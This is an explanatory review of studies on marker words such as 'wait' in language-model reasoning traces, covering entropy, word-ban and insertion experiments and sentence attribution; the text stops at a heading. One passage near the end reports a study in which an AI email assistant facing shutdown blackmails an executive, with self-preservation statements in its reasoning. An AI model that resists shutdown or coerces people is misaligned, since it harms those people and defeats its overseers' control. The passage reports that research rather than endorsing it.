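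More fundamentally, mutual information is an awkward measure of progress on a mathematics problem. The question "17 boxes of 12, minus 30" already determines the answer, so someone with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty left after reading it. Working through the problem makes the answer easier to extract, but in the technical sense it adds no information to the question. If the activations at the first token preserved the whole question, S would be at its maximum before the model had reasoned at all. Qian and colleagues note that the total is limited, and that longer traces can't keep adding information and may add noise. They present the bounds as a guide for traces of a fixed length.

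### What the estimator measures

It is also unclear how the reported scores were computed. HSIC is estimated from many pairs, but each problem has only one h_t at each token and one h_y. The paper doesn't explain where the other pairs come from. They can't simply come from the 100 problems, because the paper plots separate curves for individual problems.

*Integrated and Cross-Architecture Interpretation of LLM Reasoning* (Yauw, Kou and Yang, 2026), a follow-up study that follows the original implementation, mentions "a 512-dimensional subsample" of the activations. This suggests that each pair may consist of one coordinate of h_t and the matching coordinate of h_y. If so, the score measures how well one vector's coordinates predict the other's. This is a kind of similarity between two vectors, which is quite different from the mutual information in the bounds, which concerns how activations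 and answers vary together across many problems.

The scores are also oddly large. With a Gaussian kernel, the published formula can't give a result above 1, because the diagonal of each centred table sums to at most n − 1 and, for tables of this kind, the numerator can't exceed the product of those two sums. But the average scores for the Qwen models range from 1.3 to 4.0, so they must come from a rescaled or different formula.

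The peaks are still meaningful because some tokens have activations that are unusually related to those for the correct solution, at least by this measure. But the scores aren't in bits, so nobody can use them in the bounds to calculate how much a peak lowers the error rate.

### A partial replication

Yauw and colleagues tested three of the original six models on 200 problems each in grade-school mathematics, programming, logic and common sense. They again found peaks at words like "So", "Wait", "Okay" and "Hmm", along with "Total", "First" and "Calculate". In the 7B Qwen model's programming traces, the peaks fell mostly on punctuation and operators.

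The words at the peaks depended on the bandwidth. In that model's mathematics and programming traces, most peaks fell on punctuation and spaces at bandwidths of 25 or less, and on words such as "So", "Let" and "That" at bandwidths of 100 or more. On logic problems, 41.5% of traces had a peak at a bandwidth of 10, none did at 25 or 50, and 60.5% did at 200. Anyone who picks the bandwidth that gives the most sensible-looking words will tend to find discourse markers.

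Some peaks occur at the first token of the output, before any reasoning. The 14B Qwen model began all 200 of its mathematics traces with "Okay", and the 7B model began 192 of its traces with "First". The opening token was a peak 27% to 58% of the time, depending on the model, and it was the peak most likely to recur when the model solved the same problem again. These peaks can't mark a step where the model worked something out, because it had only processed the question by then.

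Other peaks recurred much less. The researchers ran each mathematics problem three times with different random seeds and divided the number of peak tokens found in all three runs by the number found in any of them. Among problems with peaks, the average ratio was 0.28 for the 14B Qwen model, 0.23 for the 7B Qwen model and 0.09 for the 8B Llama model. Yauw and colleagues take this to mean that the tendency to have peaks is stable, but the particular tokens vary from run to run.

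In their figures, both models also did about as well on problems without peaks as on problems with them. The 14B Qwen model had no peaks in any run on 106 of the 200 problems. It got 99 of these right all three times (93%), compared with 89 of the 94 problems with peaks (95%). The corresponding figures for the 7B model were 58 of 72 without peaks (81%) and 101 of 128 with them (79%). These are easy problems, and peaks may matter more on hard ones.

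Yauw and colleagues report that problems the model solves by "genuine" reasoning have fewer peaks than those it solves by luck. However, they count reasoning as genuine only if all three runs are correct and share at least one peak, so the comparison is circular. The reported direction also seems wrong, since at least 94 of the 120 "lucky" problems for the 14B model had no peaks.

### Which words have high entropy

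Token entropy is easier to interpret because researchers can compute it exactly from the model's next-token probabilities: H_t = −Σ p log p, summed over the vocabulary. Token entropy doesn't involve the correct answer.

Wang and colleagues calculated token entropy for Qwen3-8B on two years of AIME problems. Only 20% of tokens had an entropy above 0.672. If they used natural logarithms, as is usual, that is slightly less than the entropy of an even choice between two tokens (0.693). They then averaged the entropy for every token that occurred more than 100 times. The 100 tokens with the highest averages included "wait", "however", "thus", "unless", "since" and "because", as well as words that introduce assumptions, such as "suppose" and "define". The tokens with the lowest averages were mostly word endings, pieces of code and parts of mathematical expressions.

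The pattern also appears in a larger sample. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) examined 45.9 million tokens from three R1-trained Qwen models on seven datasets. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy, and most of the high-entropy tokens were transition words. But the word chart behind the second finding included only complete English words, so it can't show how many high-entropy tokens are numbers or symbols.

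Wang and colleagues call tokens above the threshold "forking tokens" because they think the reasoning can branch there. To test this, they varied the temperature, the number that scores are divided by before they are converted into probabilities. A higher temperature makes the choice of token more random. Lowering it only at the forking tokens hurt accuracy on AIME more than lowering it only at the others. Raising it did much less harm at the forking tokens than elsewhere, where it could turn the output into nonsense. This makes sense whether the forks are in reasoning or in wording, since replacing "So" with "Thus" does no damage, but replacing the second half of a word or a digit in a sum does.

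Each entropy value also applies to a specific position in the text, so "wait" may have a high average entropy and still be almost certain in some places. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) adds that the token a model draws at a high-entropy position often has a low probability.

### Training on the top 20%

The best-known result in Wang and colleagues' paper concerns reinforcement learning, which normally adjusts the probability of every token in a response. They updated the model using only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy in each batch. The model still wrote complete responses, but the other 80% of the tokens did not directly affect what it learned.

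| Base model | Average accuracy, all tokens | Average accuracy, top 20% | Average response length, all tokens | Average response length, top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 53.7% | 54.2% | 4,022 | 5,508 |
| Qwen3-14B | 61.4% | 64.4% | 4,752 | 7,628 |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.6% | 70.7% | 5,849 | 7,227 |

The averages cover six mathematics benchmarks. Most of the 32B model's gain came from AIME 2025, where its score rose from 45.6% to 56.7%, and AIME 2024, where it rose from 55.8% to 63.5%. On two other benchmarks it improved by about half a point or less. The 8B model did substantially worse when trained on only the bottom 80% than with ordinary training. The researchers also tried a Llama model, but it scored so low on AIME that they consider the result less convincing.

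This is partly due to how the updates work. When training makes a chosen token more likely, it raises that token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. This factor is 0.01 for a token with a probability of 0.99 and 0.7 for one with a probability of 0.3. Tokens the model was almost certain to write therefore have little effect even in ordinary training. *What Broke & Why* (2026) found this pattern in a small test with 2,048 token positions from mathematics problems. The 10% with the highest entropy accounted for 70.3% of the change that reinforcement learning made to the model's predictions, and the top half accounted for 99.8%.

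This doesn't explain why the larger models did better when trained on fewer tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that the restriction keeps the model exploring for longer, because overall entropy stayed higher during training. Responses also grew longer, by 24% for the 32B model and 61% for the 14B model, which may have helped on the hardest problems.

The experiment trained on every token above the entropy threshold, whatever the word, and didn't test markers like "wait" separately. Most markers have high entropy, but they could still be a minority of high-entropy tokens. The result therefore doesn't show that markers themselves are important, though it is often taken as evidence that they are.

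### Forks in wording and forks in reasoning

Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, separate the two kinds of fork. They list 71 connectives, add formatting tokens, and call everything else content. Let s be the total probability that the next token is on the list. The entropy then splits exactly into three parts:

H = h(s) + s × H(connectives) + (1 − s) × H(content)

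The first term is the uncertainty about whether the next token is on the list. The second is the uncertainty about which listed token it is, and the third is the uncertainty about which content token it is if it isn't on the list.

Suppose sentence 6 of the pencil trace has a 50% chance of starting with "The" and a 12.5% chance each of starting with "So", "Thus", "Therefore" or "Hence". The entropy at that position is 2 bits. Now suppose that in sentence 3, after "7 times 12 is", the model gives 84 a probability of 0.7 and 74 a probability of 0.3, treating each number as one token. The entropy there is 0.88 bits. Ranking by entropy therefore puts the choice of connective above the calculation, even though the connective has no effect on the answer and the calculation determines whether the model makes a mistake.

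Papamichalis and Ruane then measured how often high entropy comes from the listed tokens. In Qwen2.5 models with extra mathematical training and a small model trained on R1's output, these tokens accounted for 26% to 41% of the 20% of positions with the highest entropy. The share was 19% to 24% in other Qwen2.5 models and at most 3% in the much older GPT-2 and Pythia models. So even in the models where connectives have the largest share, most high-entropy positions have high entropy because of content. The shares depend on the list, and adding ordinary function words to it makes them larger.

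The choice of connective can matter, since "Wait" and "Therefore" often lead to very different sentences. In the small R1-trained model, Papamichalis and Ruane found 0.81 nats (about 1.2 bits) of mutual information between a connective and the first content token after it, so the connective helps predict what follows. Some of this is probably grammar, because "since" and "however" call for different continuations even when the reasoning is the same, but the result still shows that connectives are more than decoration.

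They also tested whether such scores can identify the tokens worth keeping. They cut traces down to the highest-scoring tokens, gave them back to the model and checked its answers. Accuracy rose by 2 to 33 percentage points when the scoring ignored the listed tokens. However, a quarter to a half of the accuracy came from places where the trace had already stated the answer. After they removed those places, none of the token scores did better than keeping a random unbroken block of the trace.

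### Entropy in failed attempts

High entropy is also more common when a model gets the answer wrong. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) found that low-entropy tokens were distributed almost identically in successful and failed attempts, but that failed attempts had more tokens with very high entropy. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) found higher entropy in failed attempts for six training methods and two model sizes, including among attempts at the same questions. This makes it less likely that harder questions alone explain the difference, a possibility that was the main reason to doubt hedging words as predictors of errors.

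The same paper argues that entropy mixes uncertainty about whether an attempt will succeed with uncertainty about which method to use. In sentence 2 of the pencil trace, the model could have worked out 20 times 12 and subtracted 3 times 12 instead of splitting 17 into 10 and 7. This is a real choice between methods, but both lead to 174. Uncertainty about whether 7 times 12 is 74 or 84 could produce the same entropy, but choosing 74 would lead to a wrong answer unless the model corrected it later.

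## Experiments that remove or insert marker words

Mutual information and entropy show what coincides with a marker. To test whether the marker itself makes a difference, researchers stop a model from writing it, or insert it into the model's output, and compare scores with and without the change.

### How a ban works

Suppression bans a word by changing its score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. Suppose only "Now", "Wait" and "So" can follow sentence 4 of the pencil trace, with scores of 1.61, 1.10 and 0.69. The exponentials of these scores are about 5, 3 and 2, which gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. To ban "Wait", a program replaces its score with minus infinity. The exponential for "Wait" becomes 0 and the other two add up to 7, so the probabilities become 0.71 for "Now" (5/7), 0 for "Wait" and 0.29 for "So" (2/7).

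After the ban, "Now" is still 2.5 times as likely as "So", so the ban doesn't favour any particular replacement. Whether the model keeps the correction depends on the rest of the sentence. "Now, 7 times 12 is 84, not 74" would keep it, while "Now I subtract 30" would lead to 164.

Each spelling of a word needs its own ban, since "wait", "Wait" and "WAIT" are different tokens. Words made of several tokens are harder to ban. Yu and colleagues block the last token of a word like "Alternatively" once the model has written the others. The model then has to continue with a different token, which could leave a fragment of the word in the trace.

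Researchers can also ask the model to avoid marker words. Yu and colleagues added an instruction to the question, telling the model to use "formal, objective language only" and to avoid a list of words. The model can still produce any word under such a prompt, and it may change much more than its vocabulary, for instance by explaining less or skipping checks. The prompt also contains the words the model is supposed to avoid.

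### Bans that hurt and bans that don't

Qian and colleagues stopped models from generating words found at mutual information peaks, then tested the models on grade-school problems (GSM8K), 500 harder problems (MATH500) and AIME 2024. Scores fell considerably as more of these words were banned, though not steadily, and some rose for a while. Banning the same number of other, randomly chosen tokens had little effect. They noticed that a model that couldn't write "Wait" sometimes wrote "But wait", so the ban apparently missed the lower-case form.

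If the random tokens came from the whole vocabulary, banning them is a weak comparison. These models have vocabularies of more than 100,000 tokens, most of which would never appear in a solution to a mathematics problem. Banning a handful at random would hardly change the text, whereas banning "So" and "Let" changes the way many sentences begin. A fairer comparison would ban equally common words.

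*Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency* reached nearly the opposite conclusion with a method called NoWait. The method uses a list of 17 words drawn from 32 runs of the model QwQ-32B on AIME 2025. They include hesitation markers such as "wait", "hmm", "oh" and "maybe", words for checking such as "verify", and common words such as "but", "now" and "other". The researchers banned every token that contained one of these words, except accidental matches such as "Ohio", which they excluded by hand. The table gives accuracy before and after the ban, with the change in length in brackets.

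| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3% → 95.5% (−30%) | 73.3% → 71.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 68.0% (−31%) |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0% → 96.0% (−29%) | 70.0% → 69.3% (−26%) | 59.3% → 62.7% (−23%) |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5% → 96.7% (−13%) | 81.3% → 83.3% (−16%) | 66.7% → 64.4% (−14%) |

Five runs on 30 AIME problems give 150 answers, so a difference of two percentage points is three answers, and most of the AIME differences could be due to chance. The reductions in length are much clearer.

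The two models tested on images scored lower on all four tests, by between 0.1 and 7.3 points. These results are less favourable than the abstract's claim of shorter traces "without compromising model utility". The largest drop was for Kimi-VL on the EMMA-mini test, where accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5% as traces became 60% shorter.

Smaller text models also did badly on some tests. Qwen3 models with 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters lost about as little as Qwen3-32B on AMC 2023, but they lost more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The paper attributes these losses to distillation, in which a model learns by imitating a stronger model, and argues that distilled models depend on the reflection words in the text they imitated. That may be right, but the distilled models were also the smaller ones, so the comparison can't separate the effect of distillation from the effect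 of size.

### Banning only the hesitant "wait"

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, tried a more selective ban. They had a language model label the reflections in 500 traces. Its labels matched human ones about 81% of the time on 20 problems. They found that the first word of a confirmatory reflection tended to have a lower probability than the first word of other reflections. So they banned "wait" only where its probability was below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, the model can write "wait" where its probability is 0.6 but not where it is 0.2.

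The experiments covered five models on GSM8K, MATH500, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024, with up to 32,000 tokens per response. The reported savings of 8% to 19% come from choosing the best threshold for each model after the fact, which makes the method look slightly better than it is. The results at the strictest threshold, 0.9, are more informative because it removes nearly every "wait". Average accuracy fell in all five models, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. GSM8K scores barely changed, but AIME 2024 scores fell in every model, by 1.6 to 4.1 points. Models seem to manage without the word on easy problems but lose a little accuracy on hard ones.

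The ban did more harm when the researchers also used it during reinforcement learning, in which they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to give shorter correct answers. Without any ban, the model averaged 66.6% on three benchmarks. When they applied the ban, at the 0.3 threshold, to a quarter of the responses generated in training, the model averaged 65.7% and wrote 16% less. When they applied it to all the responses, the average fell to 62.3% and the output was barely any shorter.

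### A longer list and better controls

Yu and colleagues tested a list of more than 30 words on two distilled DeepSeek models, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. The benchmarks were GSM8K, AIME 2024, BIG-Bench Hard (a mixture of difficult reasoning tasks) and MMLU-Pro (which covers academic subjects). The table shows average accuracy for a single response.

| Model and setting | BIG-Bench Hard | MMLU-Pro | AIME 2024 | GSM8K |
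|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, unchanged | 28.0% | 7.7% | 15.1% | 78.6% |
| 1.5B, prompt | 33.1% | 9.4% | 6.7% | 78.2% |
| 1.5B, ban | 28.5% | 8.9% | 10.1% | 75.6% |
| 7B, unchanged | 63.7% | 38.7% | 21.6% | 91.2% |
| 7B, prompt | 61.6% | 32.7% | 23.3% | 87.7% |
| 7B, ban | 66.0% | 41.5% | 23.4% | 89.5% |

The ban improved the larger model's performance on three benchmarks and worsened it on GSM8K. The smaller model's AIME score fell by a third under the ban and by more than half under the prompt.

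Unlike Qian and colleagues, Yu and colleagues ran controls, repeating each test with random words and with words about as frequent as the markers. Banning the frequency-matched words also improved the 7B model, from 63.7% to 64.9% on BIG-Bench Hard and from 38.7% to 39.4% on MMLU-Pro. The marker ban's gains were about twice as large on BIG-Bench Hard and four times as large on MMLU-Pro. So some of the benefit comes from banning common words of any kind.

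The prompt's effect looks even less specific to markers. Telling the 1.5B model to avoid random words raised its BIG-Bench Hard score from 28.0% with no prompt to 32.4%, close to the 33.1% it scored with the prompt that listed markers. Most of the gain probably comes from asking for formal language.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the effects are specific to markers, because banning markers nearly always gave better scores than banning the control words. But the control words include "total", "value", "first" and "left" in some conditions and "that", "this" and "each" in others, and a model needs these words to do arithmetic or write ordinary English. Sentence 1 of the pencil trace contains "the total number of pencils", and it would be harder to rephrase without "total" than sentence 5 would be without "Wait". The controls therefore show that models can do without markers more easily than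 many other words, but not that markers have a special role in reasoning.

### Checking without the words

Models can still reflect when marker words are banned. Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini classify responses by whether the model checked or revised its reasoning before the answer, after the answer, both or not at all. With the markers banned, much of the 7B model's output still contained reflection. On GSM8K, almost none of its reflective responses became unreflective. In one response about apples, the model found a contradiction, wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", reread the problem and changed its answer, without using any banned word.

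Some of GPT-5.4-mini's labels may be wrong, but one probable bias would have made this result less likely. Three of the four examples of reflection in its instructions contain "Wait", which could make it miss reflection without the word. It was also instructed to label incomplete responses as unreflective, so it may have missed checks in responses that ran out of tokens.

The prompt had almost the reverse effect. On GSM8K, it turned many of the 7B model's reflective responses into unreflective ones. But on MMLU-Pro, telling a model to avoid "wait" sometimes made it use the word more often, perhaps because the prompt mentioned it. In those cases, a monitor that counted the word would record more apparent reflection even though the model had been told not to show any.

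Liu, Shen and colleagues show how banning "Wait" can have different effects at different places in a trace. They took points where a model had written "Wait" and had it continue several times from each. At one point, the alternatives included "Let me double-check" and "Just to make sure I didn't make a mistake", so the model would still have checked its work without "Wait". At another, the alternatives were "So", "Therefore" and "Thus", each followed by the same calculation, so a ban would remove the check along with the word.

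Some models almost never write "wait" even when it isn't banned. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, from one of the reinforcement learning runs that Kou and colleagues examined, scores 91.4% on MATH500 and wrote "wait" four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Other openers on their list, such as "hmm", "hold on" and "let me check", didn't take its place. In one respect this is better evidence than a ban, because nobody interfered with the model while it was writing. But it doesn't show that a model that has learned to use "wait" can stop using it without performing worse.

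### Adding "Wait" at the end

Muennighoff and colleagues ran the opposite experiment in January 2025, adding "Wait" when a model was about to stop. They call this method budget forcing. In their example, the model has counted two r's in "raspberry". After the added "Wait", it rereads the question, counts again and finds three.

The method's gain of two AIME problems could have come from the word itself or only from the additional tokens. Muennighoff and colleagues tested this by forcing the model to continue twice, using different words or no word. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

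| Continuation | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not forced | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| Forced, no word | 50.0% | 90.2% | 55.1% |
| "Alternatively" | 50.0% | 92.2% | 59.6% |
| "Hmm" | 50.0% | 93.0% | 59.6% |
| "Wait" | 53.3% | 93.0% | 59.6% |

Forcing the model to continue without an inserted word lowered its scores on two benchmarks, so extra tokens alone don't explain the results. The choice of word made little difference. All three words gave the same score on GPQA, and "Wait" solved only one more of the 30 AIME problems than the others. Gains levelled off by the sixth forced continuation, and forcing too many made the model repeat itself in loops.

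Qian and colleagues tried a similar method on a distilled Llama model, appending one of 15 words from their peaks, including "So", "Hmm" and "Therefore", whenever the model finished before reaching its token limit. On GSM8K and MATH500, this method did better than the original model at the same token limit. On AIME 2024, it was sometimes worse at intermediate limits and did better only above 6,144 tokens. The original model was free to stop early, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the words from the effect of the additional writing.

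Later tests have mostly been disappointing. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* appended "Wait" to complete responses to AIME 2024 problems and had the models continue. A distilled DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters scored 77.8% before the first "Wait", and its score was the same after the first and second. It kept the same answer 98.9% of the time after the first. Three other models improved by 1.7 to 3.3 points after two additions. One of them, DeepSeek-V3, repeated its previous response word for word 86.7% of the time after the second "Wait", often after an opening such as "Let's re-check this". Some models alternated between a right and a wrong answer, so the final score depended on when the experimenter stopped adding "Wait".

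A model's training seems to matter more than the word inserted. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) used "Wait", "Alternatively", "But hold on" and "But wait" to force up to eight continuations from differently trained versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The version trained with the paper's own method did better than the others with two, four or six continuations, but its performance dipped at eight. A version trained with an older method, STaR, got steadily worse. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) replaces "Wait" with a new token whose internal representation is learned through reinforcement learning. The new token has no ordinary meaning, so its effect on the model can't depend on what "wait" means to a reader.

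Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues ran the newest test in *Budget Internalization* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with a limit of 4,000 tokens per response. Afterwards the model kept its answers short even when allowed 64,000 tokens, and on AIME it scored about 30 points below the original model, which used the extra room. To see whether the trained model was just stopping too early, they deleted its final answer, appended "Wait" and had it continue, up to four times. Accuracy did not change on AIME, but rose by 2.7 points on GPQA Diamond and 5.0 points on LiveCodeBench, a programming test. The model wrote only about 2,600 to 2,700 more tokens per problem, so appending "Wait" did not restore the original model's long explorations.

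### Why the results disagree

The studies probably differ most in their word lists. Only "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" appear in all three main lists, if the 15 words that Qian and colleagues inserted are a fair guide to what they banned. Qian and colleagues' list also includes "so", "therefore", "since" and "if", which the other two leave out. In the pencil trace, the NoWait list would block only the "Wait" in sentence 5. Yu and colleagues' list would also block "I" in sentences 1 and 2. Qian and colleagues' list would block all of these plus "So" and "Therefore", affecting six of the eight sentences. A model that performs well without hesitation markers may still perform badly without the ordinary words that introduce its next calculation.

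Token limits can reverse the effect of banning marker words. Yu and colleagues stopped every response at 4,096 tokens, and their ban raised a 7B model's AIME score from 21.6% to 23.4%. Liu, Shen and colleagues allowed the same model 32,000 tokens, and banning nearly every "wait" lowered its score from 50.8% to 47.1%. Without a ban, the model wrote an average of 13,782 tokens per problem under the longer limit, so many responses must have ended before they reached an answer under the shorter one. In that case, a ban that shortens responses can raise the score just by letting more of them finish. The two studies also banned different lists of words, so the limit may not be the whole explanation.

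The 1.5B model's results on MMLU-Pro suggest the same problem. Most of the questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. The unchanged model scored 7.7%, so it must often have failed to give a usable answer. An improvement to 8.9% is very weak evidence that its reasoning improved.

The ban's measured effect also depends on how many attempts the model gets. Yu and colleagues emphasise pass@16, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 16 attempts. With the ban, the 7B model's pass@16 rose from 48.1% to 58.8% on AIME and from 97.3% to 98.3% on GSM8K, even though single-attempt accuracy fell there. The two measures can move in opposite directions. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a model has a 90% chance on one problem and no chance on another, and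 a ban changes these to 70% and 10%. Its average accuracy falls from 45% to 40%, but its pass@16 rises from 50% to 91%.

Yu and colleagues take the higher pass@16 as a sign that correct reasoning becomes easier to reach. That is plausible on AIME, where answers are integers from 0 to 999, but on multiple-choice questions a model can also reach the right answer by guessing. Sixteen random guesses among ten options include the right one 81% of the time. Average accuracy is the relevant measure for people who use a model, because they normally get one response.

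Model size is a less convincing explanation. Yu and colleagues suggest that larger models are less affected by a ban because they have more ways of saying the same thing. That would also fit the losses of the small Qwen3 models under NoWait. But when Liu, Shen and colleagues banned only "wait", models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters had similar losses. Perhaps size matters only when the list of banned words is long enough to include the obvious substitutes, since any model can use another phrase when the list is short.

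### Needed, useful and informative

Models can easily find substitutes for a banned word, so if performance doesn't drop, the model can manage without that word but may still need the check it introduced. If performance does drop, the ban may have removed something useful or merely pushed the model into text unlike anything it saw in training.

Neither result settles whether the word is a good sign when the model writes it freely. Two studies of DeepSeek's distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model illustrate the difference. Liu, Shen and colleagues banned "wait" wherever its probability was below 0.7, and average accuracy stayed at 88.2% while traces became 11% shorter. Hwang and colleagues found that the same model's average probability of opening a new paragraph with "Wait" was 25.8% in traces that ended in a wrong answer and 15.4% in traces that ended in a right one. So the model could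 do without most uses of the word, even though the word's probability was related to whether the answer was correct.

In budget forcing, the experimenter adds "Wait" to every trace at the point where the model tries to stop, whether the answer is right or wrong. The added word may prompt a useful recount, as it did with "raspberry", but it is not evidence of whether the earlier answer was right.

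## Measuring which sentences affect the answer

Attribution studies try to identify which steps of a trace led to the answer, whereas a ban on "wait" tests only whether a model can do without the word. Most of these studies change or remove one sentence at a time in a finished trace and measure how the answer changes. Some find that sentences expressing doubt have a large effect, but that isn't evidence about the particular words that express the doubt.

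### Replacing a sentence and starting again

Bogdan and colleagues calculate a sentence's counterfactual importance in four steps:

1. Cut the trace just before the sentence and let the model continue 100 times. Each continuation opens with a new sentence in that place.
2. Cut the trace just after the sentence and let the model continue another 100 times.
3. From the first group, keep only the continuations whose opening sentence differs in meaning from the original. The embeddings of the two sentences must have a similarity below 0.8, which is the median for such pairs.
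4. Compare the final answers. If an answer's share is p in the first group and q in the second, the importance is the sum of p × log(p/q) over all answers. This quantity is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence.

Sentence 5 of the pencil trace is "Wait, 7 times 12 is 84, not 74." Suppose that continuations give 174 half the time and 164 half the time when a different sentence replaces it, but give 174 in 80% of cases and 164 in 20% when it is kept. The sentence's importance is then 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.2), or about 0.32 bits. The score would be the same if keeping the sentence led to 164 in 80% of cases and 174 in 20%, so it doesn't show which answer the sentence makes more likely.

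The continuations that keep sentence 4 can be reused as those that replace sentence 5, so each sentence needs only 100 new ones. An average trace of 144 sentences still needs about 14,400 continuations, which explains why the study is small. The main experiments used a distilled DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters, and the researchers repeated some of them on a distilled Llama model with 8 billion. They ran the larger model ten times on each of 1,000 competition problems, picked ten that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and analysed one correct and one incorrect trace for each. They left out the part of each trace where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, so the results don't cover double-checking after the answer has settled.

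GPT-4o sorted the sentences by function. About a third were calculations, 15.5% were plans and 14.0% were "uncertainty management", which included confusion, re-evaluation and backtracking. Checks of earlier steps were a separate category.

### Why forced answers and resampling disagree

Making the model answer immediately after each sentence gives calculations higher importance scores, whereas resampling gives higher scores to plans and expressions of uncertainty. Bogdan and colleagues found this difference in the Llama model too.

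The two tests can rate different sentences as important. In the pencil trace, a forced answer would probably change at sentence 7, which calculates 174. But once sentence 6 has given the total as 204, nearly every continuation will subtract 30, so sentence 7 has little counterfactual importance. A low counterfactual score therefore means that the model would usually have reached the same answer anyway, though it may still need to do the calculation.

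One of the ten problems is to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits. This is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three bits. The share of continuations that reach the correct answer falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12. In sentence 13, which begins "Alternatively, maybe I can calculate the value", the model proposes converting the number to decimal, and the share rises sharply. The forced-answer test doesn't detect this rise because the model has announced a plan but hasn't carried it out.

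Sentence 13 opens with the hesitation marker "Alternatively" and has the highest counterfactual importance in the trace. The researchers published five alternatives to it. One of them, "Let me try converting the number to decimal first", has no hesitation marker and also led to the right answer. Another, "Let me think about the conversion process", led to a wrong answer. The plan to convert to decimal probably matters more than the marker, although five alternatives aren't enough to be sure.

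The high average score for uncertainty is also hard to interpret. When the model rewrote a sentence expressing uncertainty, the new sentence usually expressed uncertainty too. Much of the comparison may therefore be between two doubts, such as "Is 7 times 12 really 74?" and "Should I subtract the 30 first?" If so, a high score would mean that the subject of the doubt affects the answer, and the study would provide little evidence about the effect of removing doubt altogether.

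### Following the model's attention

The second method in the study uses the model's internal attention weights. When a model processes a token, components called attention heads draw information from earlier tokens, and each head gives every earlier token a weight. Bogdan and colleagues averaged these weights over pairs of sentences at least four sentences apart. Some heads, which they call receiver heads, concentrated on a few earlier sentences. They identified these heads by kurtosis, a statistic that is high when a few values are far from the rest.

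Receiver heads tended to focus attention on the same sentences, mostly plans, expressions of uncertainty and checks. Disabling many of them also reduced accuracy more than disabling other heads. On 32 problems, the model's accuracy was 64% with all its heads. It fell to 28% when the researchers disabled 512 receiver heads out of 1,920 heads, and to 37% when they mainly disabled other heads in the same layers. With 256 heads disabled, the figures were 49% and 53%, too close to show a clear difference.

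*Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) uses the same kind of attention score on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters and also finds that many of the highest-scoring sentences are plans or self-reflection. But attention is not a direct measure of influence, and a sentence's position affects its score, since a later sentence shares the model's attention with a larger number of earlier ones.

Bogdan and colleagues' third method blocks all attention to one sentence and measures how much the model's predictions for each later sentence change. In the binary problem, the method linked sentence 12, which begins "But wait, I should make sure", to the point where the model found two conflicting answers and to its later explanation of the conflict. The method can separate a sentence's direct effects from those that pass through other sentences. However, the model never encounters a blocked sentence in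 normal use, so some of the measured change may come from the blocking itself.

The methods agree only modestly. The rank correlation with resampling was 0.22 for receiver-head scores and 0.20 for blocked attention, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. For blocked attention, it rose to 0.34 among sentences fewer than five apart. The researchers consider these values substantial because resampling is noisy and the methods measure partly different things. Still, the sentences ranked most important would often differ between methods. For example, checks receive a lot of attention from receiver heads but have low counterfactual importance.

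### When a deleted idea comes back

Resampling assigns little importance to sentence 5 of the pencil trace if the model would usually correct the 74 a few lines later without it, even though the correction is essential.

*Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this problem with a stricter score that uses only continuations in which the idea never reappears. The researchers also counted how many times they had to resample before an idea stopped reappearing, and called this number the idea's resilience. They tested four models in a fictional scenario in which an AI email assistant is about to be shut down and learns that the executive responsible is having an affair. They studied traces in which the assistant decided to blackmail the executive.

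The ordinary score was about the same for every type of sentence. With the stricter score, plans had a noticeably larger effect than other sentences, while statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had almost none. These statements were also the easiest to remove, usually disappearing after one to four attempts.

The stricter score is also biased, because it selects continuations by what happens later in them. In the pencil trace, nearly all continuations that never correct the 74 will end in 164. Sentence 5 would therefore get a very high score even if the model almost always made the correction a line later. The score measures how much the answer depends on making the correction at some point, rather than on sentence 5 in particular.

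Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt, a pause or a question, such as "Wait, let me think about this more carefully." Sentences that the researchers wrote or copied from other traces barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences with the desired meaning that the model generated at that point in the trace had much larger effects, and for some targets blackmail stopped entirely.

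This complicates the interpretation of experiments that append "Wait" when a model is about to stop, because a weak effect from an inserted word doesn't rule out a stronger effect when the model writes it unprompted. Mathematics may be different, though. On competition problems, the model ignored 9% of handwritten insertions and 32% of the sentences it had generated itself.

### The True-Thinking Score

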